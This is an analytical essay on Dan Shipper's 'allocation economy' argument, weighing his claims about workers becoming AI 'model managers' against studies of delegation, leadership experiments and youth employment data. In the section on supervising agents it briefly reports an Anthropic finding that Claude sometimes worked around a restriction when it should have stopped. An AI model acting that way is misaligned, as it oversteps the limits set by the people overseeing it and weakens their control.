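# Dan Shipper's "Allocation Economy": The Argument That AI Turns Workers into Managers

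## What does the essay argue?

The "allocation economy" is Dan Shipper's name for an economy in which people earn their pay by choosing, assigning and judging work that AI does. Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, introduced the term on 19 January 2024 in *The Knowledge Economy Is Over. Welcome to the Allocation Economy*. In the present knowledge economy, as he defines it, people earn mainly by what they know and how well they apply it. He credits its rise to personal computers and the internet, from the 1970s on, and thinks language models are ending it. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems that have learned from large amounts of text and answer written instructions.

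Shipper also uses the corporate term "individual contributor", which means an employee who does the work and manages nobody. He predicts that individual contributors will become "model managers", who assign tasks to AI models and check the results.

### Shipper and Every

Shipper and Nathan Baschez started Every in 2020 as a bundle of business newsletters. By 2026, according to Platformer's *The website that created an AI clone of its editor in chief*, it had about 30 staff and published a daily newsletter, Shipper's column and podcast, and reviews of new AI models, which its writers often try before release. Every also makes an email assistant, a file organiser, a writing tool and a dictation app, and sells them with the writing in one subscription. It sells courses and consulting too, and reported total revenue of $3 million as of February 2026.

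So Shipper knows the tools well and makes his living from them. He told Platformer that the AI labs were "supporting you and also sort of competing with you", since Every builds on their models and the labs can release a rival product at any time. The essay ran beneath an advertisement for "Maximize Your Mind With ChatGPT", a four-week course that Shipper was about to teach with the clinical psychologist Gena Gorlin. Two days later, Every's digest of 21 January 2024 promoted the course again, above a summary of the essay. None of this makes the argument wrong, but readers whom the essay convinced that they needed a new skill would find lessons in it advertised on the same page.

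The publication Every calls the essay its most-read article of 2024, and republished it on 2 April that year in a week of its best AI writing. Shipper has since restated his position in *After Automation* (May 2026), which he described on a podcast as an essay on why AI creates more work for humans.

### The argument in steps

The essay starts from an idea in *ChatGPT and the Future of the Human Mind*, which Shipper had published a week earlier. He wrote there that ChatGPT technically predicts which words are likely to come next, but that in practice this makes it very good at recombining what people already know into whatever form a reader needs. In support, he cited the cognitive scientist Alison Gopnik and colleagues, who class language models with writing and the printing press as technologies for passing along existing knowledge. Shipper called all this "summarizing".

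1. ChatGPT summarises human knowledge.
2. Much of Shipper's own work turns out to be summarising. His code condenses answers from StackOverflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions; his emails condense meetings; his articles condense books.
3. He has handed the summarising to ChatGPT, and now directs it and edits what comes back.
4. Other people will probably do the same. If he already works this way, he reasons, there is "a good chance" that the habit will become widespread, and that could change the economy.
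5. What earns a knowledge worker money is having the right knowledge at the right time and using it. Computers are starting to do this faster, and sometimes just as well. The value of a worker therefore shifts to choosing which work to do, deciding whether it is good enough, and editing it when it is not.
6. Managers already spend their days this way. Anyone whose employer expects them to use AI, junior staff included, will have to take on a version of the manager's job.

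In the second half of the essay, Shipper argues that people who manage AI models will need four of the skills human managers use, including taste and the ability to evaluate talent.

The argument depends most on its fifth step, which has the least support. The earlier steps concern a chore that one man stopped doing, while the fifth is a claim about what the labour market will reward. Shipper asks what happens when computers can apply knowledge well and answers with a prediction, but he offers no wage data or economic model. In 2024 he left pay slightly vague, writing that people would be "judged" on how well they allocate. He was more explicit in *Seeing Creativity Like a Language Model*, an extract from a book in progress that Every published in late 2025. It says that the knowledge economy compensates people for what they know, and the allocation economy for how well they "portion out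 the resources of intelligence".

### Armstrong's "abstraction layer"

Shipper generalises from his own chores using an idea from his colleague Evan Armstrong, then a lead writer at Every. Armstrong had written that AI is "an abstraction layer over lower-level thinking". Shipper adds that this lower-level thinking is largely summarising.

The phrase comes from computing, where an abstraction layer hides the workings of whatever lies beneath it so that a person working on top can ignore them. Hardcore Software's *From Typewriters to Transformers* gives the standard example, which is that computer science could become its own subject because nobody needed to solder circuits to write software. Word processors did something similar for writers by taking over spell checking and formatting. The same newsletter calls AI the next such layer, and Armstrong makes the same point. On this view, Shipper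 no longer has to write summaries himself, just as programmers don't have to solder circuits, and he now works one level higher. He still uses the idea in the 2025 extract, where creative workers "move up one level of abstraction" from doing everything themselves to directing what needs doing.

The comparison helps explain why Shipper regards the change as a promotion rather than a loss, but it fits imperfectly. Programmers almost never read the machine instructions a compiler produces, because compilers are reliable. A model manager has to check the model's output, since deciding whether it is good enough is half the job. The work Shipper describes is closer to supervising a quick but uneven assistant than to programming on top of a finished layer, which is presumably why he moves from an engineering metaphor to a management one.

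### How much of knowledge work is summarising?

The answer depends on how widely one takes the word, and Shipper takes it in two ways.

In January 2024, ChatGPT could certainly summarise in the ordinary sense of making a long text short. But most knowledge work is something else, as Shipper's own experience suggests. He reported that the hard thing about writing the earlier essay "was not the summary" but everything else that went into it, including his life experience, the range of his reading and his feelings about using ChatGPT. He called summarising "creative drudgery". If he is right, handing it over removes a chore from knowledge work but leaves most of a writer's job about the same.

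A reader objected in the comments that ChatGPT did more than summarise. Shipper replied that he meant the word "in the broadest sense", to cover recombining and extending existing ideas but not coming up with completely new ones. This broad meaning supports the second step of his argument, since very little office work is completely new. A contract or a sales forecast is mostly a recombination of things somebody already knew. But the same is true of managing. A manager draws on what she already knows when she estimates how long a project will take or chooses between two drafts. If AI is good at summarising in the broad sense, it should also be able to do a fair amount of the allocating. Shipper needs a definition that includes what workers do now but excludes what managers do, and he never gives one.

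Shipper has a partial answer to this problem. In the earlier essay, he conceded that his argument doesn't depend on summarising in particular. If ChatGPT had been good at discovery and bad at summaries, he would have praised the human gift for summary instead, because people adapt and come to value whatever only they can do. The broader claim, that people move to whatever AI hasn't taken over, is easier to defend. But it is also much less specific, because it gives no reason to expect that the remaining work will look like management.

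### From one early adopter to an economy

Shipper thinks he has caught "a tiny piece of the future", and he openly proposes to predict everyone's next few years at work from his own experience. Early users are sometimes a good guide. People who kept their accounts on a home computer in 1980, for example, were doing what most offices would do later.

Still, Shipper is an unusual case to generalize from. He writes and codes, and language models handle text best. He runs the company, so he needs nobody's permission to change how he works. He was also already used to delegating as a manager, so his success in delegating to AI is fairly weak evidence about whether a junior analyst would experience the same change as a promotion, or be any good at it.

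The digest that summarised the essay also reported a Harvard Business School study of consultants, in which those who used AI completed 12.2 percent more tasks and worked 25 percent faster, with the largest gains among the weaker performers. That supports the fourth step, at least for people in jobs like Shipper's. As the digest describes it, however, the study measured how much the consultants got done and offers no evidence that their work had turned into managing.

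Shipper describes individual contributors as the people in "the rest of the economy" who do the actual work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 163.0 million people in work in the third quarter of 2026 (*Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status*). Of these, 71.6 million, or 44 percent, had management, professional or related jobs, including 10.7 million health practitioners and technicians and 9.0 million people in education and libraries. Another 30.5 million worked in sales and offices. The remaining 61 million or so, more than a third of the total, had jobs such as cooking, cleaning, building, repairing, manufacturing and driving. A home health aide may come to use a language model for her paperwork, but her employer doesn't pay her to write summaries. Shipper's argument is about desk work, but "the rest of the economy" includes many other jobs.

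### How many managers are there?

To show that only a minority of workers know how to manage, Shipper writes that the United States has "only about 1 million managers", or roughly 12 percent of all workers. Those figures can't both be right, because if 1 million people were 12 percent of the workforce, the whole workforce would number only a little over 8 million.

Shipper's percentage for managers is roughly right, but his headcount is too low by a factor of about twenty. In 2023, the last full year before the essay, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 20.9 million people in management occupations out of 161.0 million employed, or 13 percent. Its count for the third quarter of 2026 is 21.2 million out of 163.0 million, again 13 percent. The Bureau projects about 1.1 million openings a year in management occupations between 2024 and 2034, and Shipper may have mistaken an earlier projection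 of openings for the total number of managers, but this is a guess.

Any such count depends on who qualifies as a manager. The official group is broad. In the Bureau's *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*, which includes people looking for work, the group includes 1.8 million chief executives, 820,000 farmers, ranchers and other agricultural managers, and 5.6 million "managers, all other". Some of these people supervise nobody. In the preliminary slides for *What do managers do?*, University of Toronto economists Amer, Lim and Siow (2023) used a stricter test, counting only employees with "manager" in their occupational code. Using survey data from 2011 to 2018, they put managers at 10 percent of the full-time workforce. Shipper's figure in the 2025 extract is "about 10 percent", and he no longer gives a headcount.

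The slip hardly affects Shipper's main argument, which needs most workers not to be managers. That remains true if managers make up 10 to 13 percent of workers. The slip matters more for his later claim that management is a skill "only a select few know" because practising it requires a team. A million managers would be about one worker in 160, while 21 million is about one in eight, so the skill is much less rare than the headcount suggests. This matters for pay, which depends on scarcity. Shipper also expects cheap AI to give everybody the chance to learn the skill. If he is right, the supply of people who can allocate work will grow along with the demand for them, and it isn't clear that their pay will rise.

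### How fast?

Shipper doesn't expect the transition to happen overnight, although the essay's title says that the knowledge economy is over. He thinks that parts of the economy will take a very long time to catch up, "if ever". His example is a tailor in Cobble Hill, Brooklyn, who altered his trousers and had a paper sign on the wall that read "No credit cards." He expects many places to reject language models in the same way, even where they would work perfectly well, because of inertia, regulation, risk or brand. He welcomes the slow pace because it gives people time to adapt, and he sees the change as the latest stage of a long process that the economist Tyler Cowen described in *Average Is Over* (2013).

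The tailor is a slightly odd example. To take cards, a shop has to sign up with a payment company and give up a share of each sale, and the owner decides once for everybody. An office worker can open ChatGPT in a browser tab without telling anyone. Such habits may spread much faster than card readers did, though formal changes to job descriptions and pay scales could still take years.

Shipper's second limit is on how much work people will hand over. "For a while, at least", he expects AI to replace what he calls micro-skills, such as turning meeting notes into an email, rather than whole tasks from end to end. This is in tension with the promise that junior staff will become managers. Someone who delegates the meeting email and does the rest herself has a handy tool and perhaps an extra half hour in the day. She needs a manager's skills only once the work she hands over is large enough to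 go wrong in ways she wouldn't notice at a glance.

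## Do a manager's skills carry over to directing AI?

Shipper names four skills he expects model managers to share with managers of people: a coherent vision, a clear sense of taste, the ability to evaluate talent, and knowing when to get into the details. He argues for each by analogy with office life and cites no tests. The skills matter less for a chore like the meeting email than for the longer jobs people give an AI agent, a language model that can carry out many-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a code editor.

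Suppose an analyst works for a company that makes coffee machines. Her boss wants to know whether to start selling them in the Netherlands, and she assigns the market report to an agent.

### A coherent vision

Shipper defines vision as an account of the work that is articulate, specific, concise and rooted in a clear purpose. He reasons that the better a person states it, the more likely the model is to carry it out properly. He suspects that the model may not need the purpose, and that people will want one mainly to stay engaged in the work.

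If the analyst types "write a report on the Dutch coffee machine market", the agent has to guess at everything she left out, and she will probably get a general survey. In *Management as AI superpower* (One Useful Thing, January 2026), Ethan Mollick, a business school professor at the University of Pennsylvania, described a better brief. It covers the goal and the reason for it, the limits of the agent's authority, the interim and final outputs, what counts as finished, and what the agent should check before it reports back. The analyst might write that the company has to decide by March whether to sign a Dutch distributor, that the agent may not contact retailers or buy data, and that every sales figure needs two sources. Mollick notes that professions worked out such documents long ago, and he says that film directors' shot lists and the Marines' five-paragraph orders both make good prompts.

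Mollick is probably right to include the purpose in his list, because an agent that has been told about the distributor may look up distributors' margins without being asked.

One reader objected, in a comment on Mollick's essay, that managers often only think they know what they want, and that they can rethink a plan while explaining it and judging the results. The analyst may realise only on reading the first draft that the real question is whether Dutch households prefer machines that take pods. A human team might have worked on the wrong question for a week by then. An agent can start again in minutes, so a model manager can probably begin with a vaguer vision than Shipper suggests, as long as she sharpens it later.

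### A clear sense of taste

Shipper says the best managers know what they want and how to talk about it, while the worst say "It's not right" and can't explain why. He expects the same to be true of people who direct models. He also thinks taste will become more common, because language models are good at helping people put their preferences into words. In Lisbon in 2025, he still named vision and taste as necessary skills, according to Web Summit's *The allocation economy*.

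Say the analyst's draft comes back fluent but dull, with four pages on the history of Dutch coffee drinking and the recommendation at the end. "Put the recommendation first and cut whatever doesn't affect the choice of distributor" gives the agent much more to act on than "Make it better."

But a well-organised report can still be wrong. Taste alone won't show the analyst that the agent's market estimate is double the true figure; that takes some knowledge of coffee machines. Mollick thinks subject expertise helps at every stage, since an expert knows what to ask for, notices problems and can explain how to fix them. His main evidence is a class in which he asked students, mostly executives and professionals studying part-time for an MBA, to create a startup in four days. Few had ever written code. Using AI agents, most built a prototype with a working core feature, and he estimated that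 they got about ten times as far as earlier classes had in a semester. He attributes this to their experience in management and in their own fields. That is plausible, but he had no comparison group without such experience, so the tools may account for most of the improvement.

If Mollick is right about expertise, Shipper's contrast between two economies is weaker, because an employer who wants someone to direct an agent well will still pay partly for what that person knows.

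### The ability to evaluate talent

Hiring matters to managers because the quality of the work depends on who does it. Shipper thinks people who manage AI models will likewise have to know which model suits which task, assess unfamiliar models quickly, and divide complex work among several. The analyst might use one model to search Dutch sources and another to build the spreadsheet.

Shipper expects evaluating models to be easier than evaluating people, because models are cheap, always available and never bored, and return results instantly. He is right that the tests are easier to run. The analyst could ask five models to redo last year's report on Belgium, whose answers she already knows, and have all five versions by lunchtime, whereas job applicants would refuse such a test.

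Reading the results takes longer. Mollick cites GDPval, an OpenAI study that compared models with experienced professionals on real work tasks. The professionals took seven hours on average and the models took minutes, but an expert needed about an hour to check each result. At that rate, judging five models on four reports each would take the analyst 20 hours.

She would need several reports from each model because one good result is weak evidence about the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and when a model had to answer consistently across variants and repeated tries, the same five averaged 85.8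 percent. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these models would probably fail less often on ordinary questions. But each question needed just one answer, while an agent writing a report has many chances to make a mistake. If a report contains 20 figures and each has an independent 97 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 54 percent.

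Employees make mistakes too, but someone who can do a hard task can usually do easier ones. A manager who has seen an accountant handle a difficult tax return can assume that he can count mugs. She can't assume the same of a model, which makes models harder to evaluate than people in this respect. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers in the test, so the analyst might start by checking any number that the agent took from a chart.

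How reliable a model needs to be depends on the job. Mollick compares the time a person would need to do the task alone, *H*, with the time needed to instruct the AI, wait and check the result, *A*. He also considers *p*, the probability that the result is good enough. If the analyst tries the agent once and does the work herself when it fails, her expected time is *A* + (1 − *p*)*H*. This is less than *H* only if *p* is greater than *A*/*H*. If a one-hour task takes half an hour to check, the agent must succeed more than half the time before delegating saves her time, and more often still if she has to write instructions.

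Delegating to AI looks more worthwhile for longer tasks. GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, tied with or beat the professionals in GDPval 72 percent of the time. Mollick calculates that at this rate, delegating a seven-hour task saves three hours on average, which implies that *A* is about two hours. His calculation assumes that whoever checks the work can tell a failure from a success.

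### Knowing when to get into the details

Shipper describes two mistakes that inexperienced managers make. Some micromanage until they are doing the work themselves, and others delegate so freely that the work comes back badly done or irrelevant. Good managers know when to ask questions and when to leave things alone, and they accept that work can be good even if they would have done it differently.

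An analyst can go wrong by rewriting every sentence of an agent's report or by forwarding it unread. She would do better to check the few numbers on which the recommendation depends, perhaps the size of the market and the distributor's margin, and to accept prose she would have written differently.

People seem to supervise agents differently as they gain experience with them. The Decoder reported on a study by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. New users tended to approve each of the agent's steps, while experienced users let it run and stepped in when something went wrong. According to a summary of the same study on a forum of CFA UK, a body for investment professionals, new users approved everything automatically in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted more often. This looks like a manager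 learning to delegate, although it doesn't show that the users interrupted at the right moments.

People may not judge this well. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reviews research in which people accepted AI suggestions with little scrutiny and reported more confidence even after the AI had made mistakes. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on their own projects with the AI tools of early 2025. They expected the tools to make them 20 to 24 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the programmers' misjudgment still matters, because someone who can't tell whether delegating helped will find it hard to learn when to delegate.

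Professionals who use agents at least appear to care about checking. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) surveyed 99 experienced developers, and 67 named specific software qualities, such as correctness, among the things they valued when working with agents. Productivity and other aims unrelated to quality came up in 37 answers.

Shipper predicted that AI would do some of the supervising itself, because developers would build language models to "intelligently check in during crucial periods where oversight is needed." This has partly come true. According to the CFA UK summary, people doing the most complex work interrupt Claude Code less than half as often as it pauses to ask them what they mean. But Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction when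 it should have stopped, though the company says these did little harm.

A model can probably ask what an instruction means more easily than it can recognise that it is about to overstep one. The analyst's agent may well ask whether "coffee machines" includes the ones in cafés, but other matters may need her attention even if the agent doesn't raise them.

### Do good leaders of people also lead AI well?

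The most direct test of Shipper's analogy comes from Harvard researchers who were looking for a cheap way to measure leadership. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had 249 people each lead six teams of three human followers and six teams of three AI followers through a series of puzzles. The AI followers ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half started with the human teams and the rest with the AI teams, and they switched a day or two later.

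In one puzzle, the team had to identify a strange fish and the virus making it ill. Each member had some clues that the others lacked, and followers could talk only to the leader. The leader had to question them, manage the time and turn the clues into a probability for each possible answer. Human followers were assigned to leaders at random, so if a leader's teams kept beating expectations, the leader was probably the reason.

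Leadership made a large difference. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53 percent of the problems, while those one standard deviation below solved 10 percent. People who did well with one kind of team also tended to do well with the other. The correlation between their two scores was 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match, or 0.81 after correcting for measurement noise. Some of this could reflect typing speed, fluid intelligence or skill at solving similar puzzles alone, but after controlling for all three, Weidmann and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.52, or 0.69 with the correction.

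Good leaders of both humans and AI asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their followers, but they didn't write more words. They also scored higher on a game in which players assign workers to tasks, which is close to what Shipper means by allocation. The people most willing to lead either kind of team tended to be overconfident, so willingness was a poor guide to ability.

Leaders who expressed more positive emotion got better results from human teams, but not clearly from AI teams. The researchers also say they have yet to compare scores on their test with success in real jobs.

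A bigger limitation for Shipper's purposes is that the AI followers stood in for human ones and held reliable clues, so leaders did not have to choose between models or catch a confidently stated error in a long report. The experiment therefore tests questioning and combining information much better than it tests taste or the evaluation of models. It also shows only that the same people are good at both jobs, not that years of managing people make anyone better at directing AI.

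Whether a manager's skills carry over may depend on what kind of manager she is. *What Do Managers Do? An Economist's Perspective* (Benson and Shaw, 2025) distinguishes "people managers", who mainly hire, retain and train staff, from "project managers", who plan, monitor and coordinate work that several people do together. Most managers do some of both. The analyst directing her agent is almost purely a project manager, because she has nobody to retain or encourage.

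That leaves out motivating people, which seems to be a valuable part of the job. Benson and Shaw describe a study of fairly routine, technology-based work in which replacing one of the worst bosses with one of the best raised output as much as adding a tenth worker to a team of nine, apparently because the best bosses motivated people. AI agents don't need motivating, so that skill is of little use in directing them. Technical ability may count for more with AI than it does in managing people. Benson and Shaw report that companies often promote their best salespeople to manager, even though a record of collaborating with colleagues better predicts success in the role. But if Mollick is right, knowing the work well is a large part of directing AI well.

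### More coding, less managing

*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) found that an AI assistant moved people away from management. The study used data on 187,489 developers from July 2022 to July 2024 on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. GitHub gave free access to Copilot, its AI coding assistant, to developers whose projects ranked high enough on an internal list. The researchers compared developers just above and just below the cutoff, who should have been much alike because they couldn't see the ranking.

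Free access to Copilot raised coding's share of developers' activity by 5.4 percentage points, or about 12 percent, and lowered project management's share by 10 points, or about 25 percent. Both effects shrank after the first year but lasted, and they were larger among less able developers. Developers with access also worked on projects with far fewer other people. Only a minority of those eligible used Copilot, so the effect on users was probably bigger. GitHub helped fund the research, and two of the five authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

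People may be managing AI more even as they manage each other less, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that makers are becoming managers. Hoffmann and colleagues counted tasks like handling bug reports, assigning problems to colleagues and reviewing their code as project management, and all of these involve managing people. They couldn't see how developers used Copilot, so time spent directing or checking the AI would not have shown up as management.

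The tool was also very different from today's agents. This version of Copilot ran on a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 series and suggested the next stretch of code while a person typed. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) says that the wider research on AI and productivity has examined only tools that complete text or hold a conversation.

The difference matters because of how Hoffmann and colleagues explain their result. In their economic model, a worker divides her effort between core work and project management, and AI makes core work easier. When one can replace the other, she does more of whichever now takes less effort, which for these developers was writing code. An agent makes it easier to delegate the coding. By the same reasoning, developers would then delegate more, as Shipper predicts, provided that checking the results doesn't take up the time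 saved.

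## What did readers and critics object to?

The phrase "allocation economy" spread through newsletters, conference talks and futurists' posts, but sustained criticism of the essay is scarce. Every's welcome email to new subscribers lists the essay among its most popular pieces. In *From Brainpower to Resource Savvy*, a typical response, the futurist and speaker Mark van Rijmenam summarises the essay in a few sentences, asks whether the change will leave some people behind, and refers readers to Every. The essay's original page shows 15 comments, but only members can read them.

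The blogger Stephen E. Arnold doubted that many people would earn a living in an allocation economy. Terry Li, also a blogger, accepted that workers would become managers of AI, but thought they would waste time on coordination and lose their craft.

### Will only a few people gain?

Shipper raises this problem himself. He summarises Cowen's *Average Is Over* as arguing that a small group of highly skilled people who work well with computers would earn large rewards, while everyone else might fall behind. Shipper likewise expects "tremendous rewards for knowing how to allocate intelligence." He is still hopeful, because AI is cheap enough that "everyone will have the chance to be a manager". He leaves it to society to help the rest of the economy keep up, but doesn't say how.

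But being able to practise a skill doesn't mean being paid for it. Cheap guitars let almost anyone become a musician, but few earn a living by playing. Arnold makes a similar point in ArnoldIT's *An Allocation Society or a Knowledge Value System* (2024). He cites Taichi Sakaiya, a former Japanese government official, who wrote in 1985 that industrial organisations resemble symphony orchestras and that those of the future would be more like jazz bands. Arnold asks how many Duke Ellingtons there have been, guesses that "one percent of the top 10 percent" of players can support themselves, and concludes that most people will be shut out of nine-to-five jobs and financial success. He expects people with valuable knowledge to keep earning a living, but thinks the title of allocator won't help everyone else.

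Arnold presents Shipper's essay as a dismissal of Sakaiya, but Shipper never mentions Sakaiya. In the passage Arnold quotes, Sakaiya describes how organisations are arranged. Arnold himself adds the claim that few players will make a living.

The music business may also be a poor guide to office work. A few stars can take most of the money in music partly because one recording serves millions of listeners. The analyst's report on the Dutch coffee machine market is useful to one company, so a brilliant analyst elsewhere can't put her out of work by selling the same report to everybody, but might do so by directing enough agents to write a hundred different reports. How much the example of Arnold's jazz band should worry office workers therefore depends on how much more work AI lets one expert do.

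### Workers, experts and AI

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, built an economic model of this question. Everyone in it has the same amount of time and a knowledge level *z* between 0 and 1. Each job brings a problem of unknown difficulty, and *z* is the share of these problems a person can solve alone. When a worker gets stuck, she can ask an expert. Each question takes the expert a fraction *h* of the time a whole job takes, even if the expert doesn't know the answer.

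One expert can therefore serve 1/(*h*(1 − *z*)) workers. If *h* is one half, she can serve four workers who solve half of their problems alone, or ten who solve 80 percent. Without AI, the more knowledgeable people become experts and the rest become workers. The best experts work with the best workers, who interrupt them least, so they can apply their knowledge to the most jobs.

Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents, which all have the same level of knowledge. They assume computing power is plentiful, so human time is the scarce resource. In one version the AI can only answer workers' questions, while in the other it is autonomous and can also do the jobs itself.

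The table shows the wages from the paper's formulas when people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and *h* is one half, as in the paper's main illustrations. A wage of 1 equals the value of one finished job. The basic AI solves 42.5 percent of problems, like an ordinary worker in the model, and the advanced AI solves 85 percent, like an expert.

| | No AI | Basic AI, assisting | Basic AI, autonomous | Advanced AI, assisting | Advanced AI, autonomous |
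|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 1.24 | 2.00 |

An AI that only assists helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it answers their questions without competing for their jobs, while an autonomous AI helps the most knowledgeable most, because they can hand it routine work and spend their time on hard problems. Anyone whose knowledge exactly matches an autonomous AI's always loses. With the basic AI, that person's wage falls from 0.58 to 0.43. Total output is higher when the AI is autonomous, so a government that restricted autonomy to reduce inequality would lower it.

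The model partly supports Shipper. In it, a basic autonomous AI takes over routine jobs and moves some of the workers who did them into expert roles, which is close to his prediction that makers will become managers. But an advanced autonomous AI makes expert help cheap and sends the least knowledgeable human experts back to routine work. If this is right, better AI could reverse the promotion that Shipper describes.

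Ide and Talamàs's model also partly supports Arnold, because the most knowledgeable people gain from autonomous AI whether it is basic or advanced. But nobody in the main version is unemployed, because it assumes there is always more work than people and machines can do. In an extension that drops this assumption, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. Arnold's bleakest prediction therefore depends on a shortage of useful work, and he doesn't argue that there will be one.

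People in the model differ only in how much they know, so it can't show whether employers will pay for allocation as a separate skill. The model also holds each person's knowledge fixed, so it leaves out learning on the job, which is a large part of what a job is for when workers are young.

### What has happened to young workers?

Shipper wrote that even junior employees would become model managers. For that to happen, somebody has to hire them.

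In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied monthly payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees of American firms. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work AI could affect. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among older workers.

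This gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, rather than because they dismissed workers. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people use it mainly to help with their own work. This roughly fits the difference Ide and Talamàs found between autonomous and assisting AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version of the study appeared. Interest rates now seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, since it kept widening long after rates peaked.

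Remote work is another possible cause of the loss of junior jobs. HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a May 2026 working paper, based on 243 million hiring records from four English-speaking countries, which suggests that the usual explanation, AI, may be wrong. The two explanations are hard to separate because they concern many of the same jobs. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that jobs that are easier to do from home are also easier to automate. However, the American gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for remote work.

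The pattern is similar in France, where the Banque de France's *Generative AI* reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

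The evidence that AI is hurting employment is weaker in Canada. Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study of January 2026, found that employment had generally grown since late 2022 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring* reported on the agency's November follow-up, and Head Topics, in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), added that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Programming may be an exception, as Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* cites a Statistics Canada finding that hiring fell sharply in jobs that involve a lot of coding. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people were having more trouble getting work in exposed occupations, but that workers in those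 occupations were no more likely than others to lose or leave a job. It traced the increased difficulty in finding work back to 2019, too early for ChatGPT to have started it.

These figures don't match Arnold's future, in which most people have no regular job. In the American payroll data, total employment grew by about 6 percent over the period, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The figures are a bigger problem for Shipper's argument, because a senior employee who can assign work to an agent may not need a junior one to do the assigning. HCAMag cites a survey of personnel managers in the United States and Canada in which 56 percent said AI had reduced the need for senior staff to give juniors basic research, writing, data analysis and administrative work. Three in ten said they were shifting their hiring from entry-level to mid-level workers.

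The best reply on Shipper's behalf is that people no longer need an employer to give them a team. A 23-year-old whom no bank will hire can direct agents herself and perhaps start a business with them. Mollick's students managed the first steps of starting one, but most of them already knew an industry, and the 23-year-old wanted the bank job partly to learn one.

### Does directing AI waste the time it saves?

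Terry Li's undated post *Everyone Becomes Middle Management* describes demonstrations in which people direct three agents to make one PowerPoint slide. Li estimates that they spend twenty minutes coordinating work that would take ten minutes to do directly. Li argues that people hoped AI would free them from meetings and process, but each task now has its own small hierarchy, with instructions to write, drafts to review and corrections to send back.

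Li gives no source for the twenty minutes. If that figure is right, then by Mollick's rule, delegating the slide would save time only if the agents succeeded more than 200 percent of the time, which is impossible. The slide is therefore a bad task to delegate, and a report that would take all day by hand is a much better one.

People don't always realize when making their own slides would be faster than using AI. The experienced programmers whom AI tools slowed down in early 2025 made the same mistake, so some of the waste that Li describes could go unnoticed for a long time.

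Supervision also changes what people spend their effort on. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI in knowledge work. Respondents said they put less effort into producing material and more into verifying it, fitting it into their work and overseeing the task. This closely matches Li's and Shipper's descriptions. Respondents with more confidence in the AI also reported less critical thinking, which is worrying if their job is to check its output. These findings are self-reported, though, and Lee and colleagues didn't time the work.

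Li's comparison leaves out the coordination that AI removes. Founder Collective, an investment firm, describes much of middle managers' work in *The End of Middle Management* as "nudging, rescheduling, repackaging updates", and expects it to shrink as AI writes the summaries and draws up the schedules. Directing three agents is more trouble than making a slide alone, but it may be more pleasant than getting the same slide out of a designer, a researcher and a copywriter who all have other deadlines. Hoffmann and colleagues found a move away from project management, which suggests that AI does remove some of this coordination, at least with the earlier tools.

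So Li's complaint about time is strongest for small tasks that a person could easily do alone, and weaker for longer tasks or those that would otherwise need a team.

### Can taste develop without technique?

Li's other worry is harder to answer: "How do you develop taste without developing technique?" Li describes skill as knowing both what to do and how to do it. AI is getting good at the "how", which leaves people with the "what", but people may have learned the "what" by doing the "how". A potter who never touches clay loses both a physical skill and the sense of form that came with it.

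There is some evidence that people learn less when AI does the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior programmers a task that required an unfamiliar code library and let half use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for the rest. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to supervise AI. The quiz came right after a short task, so it can't show how using AI affects learning over a career.

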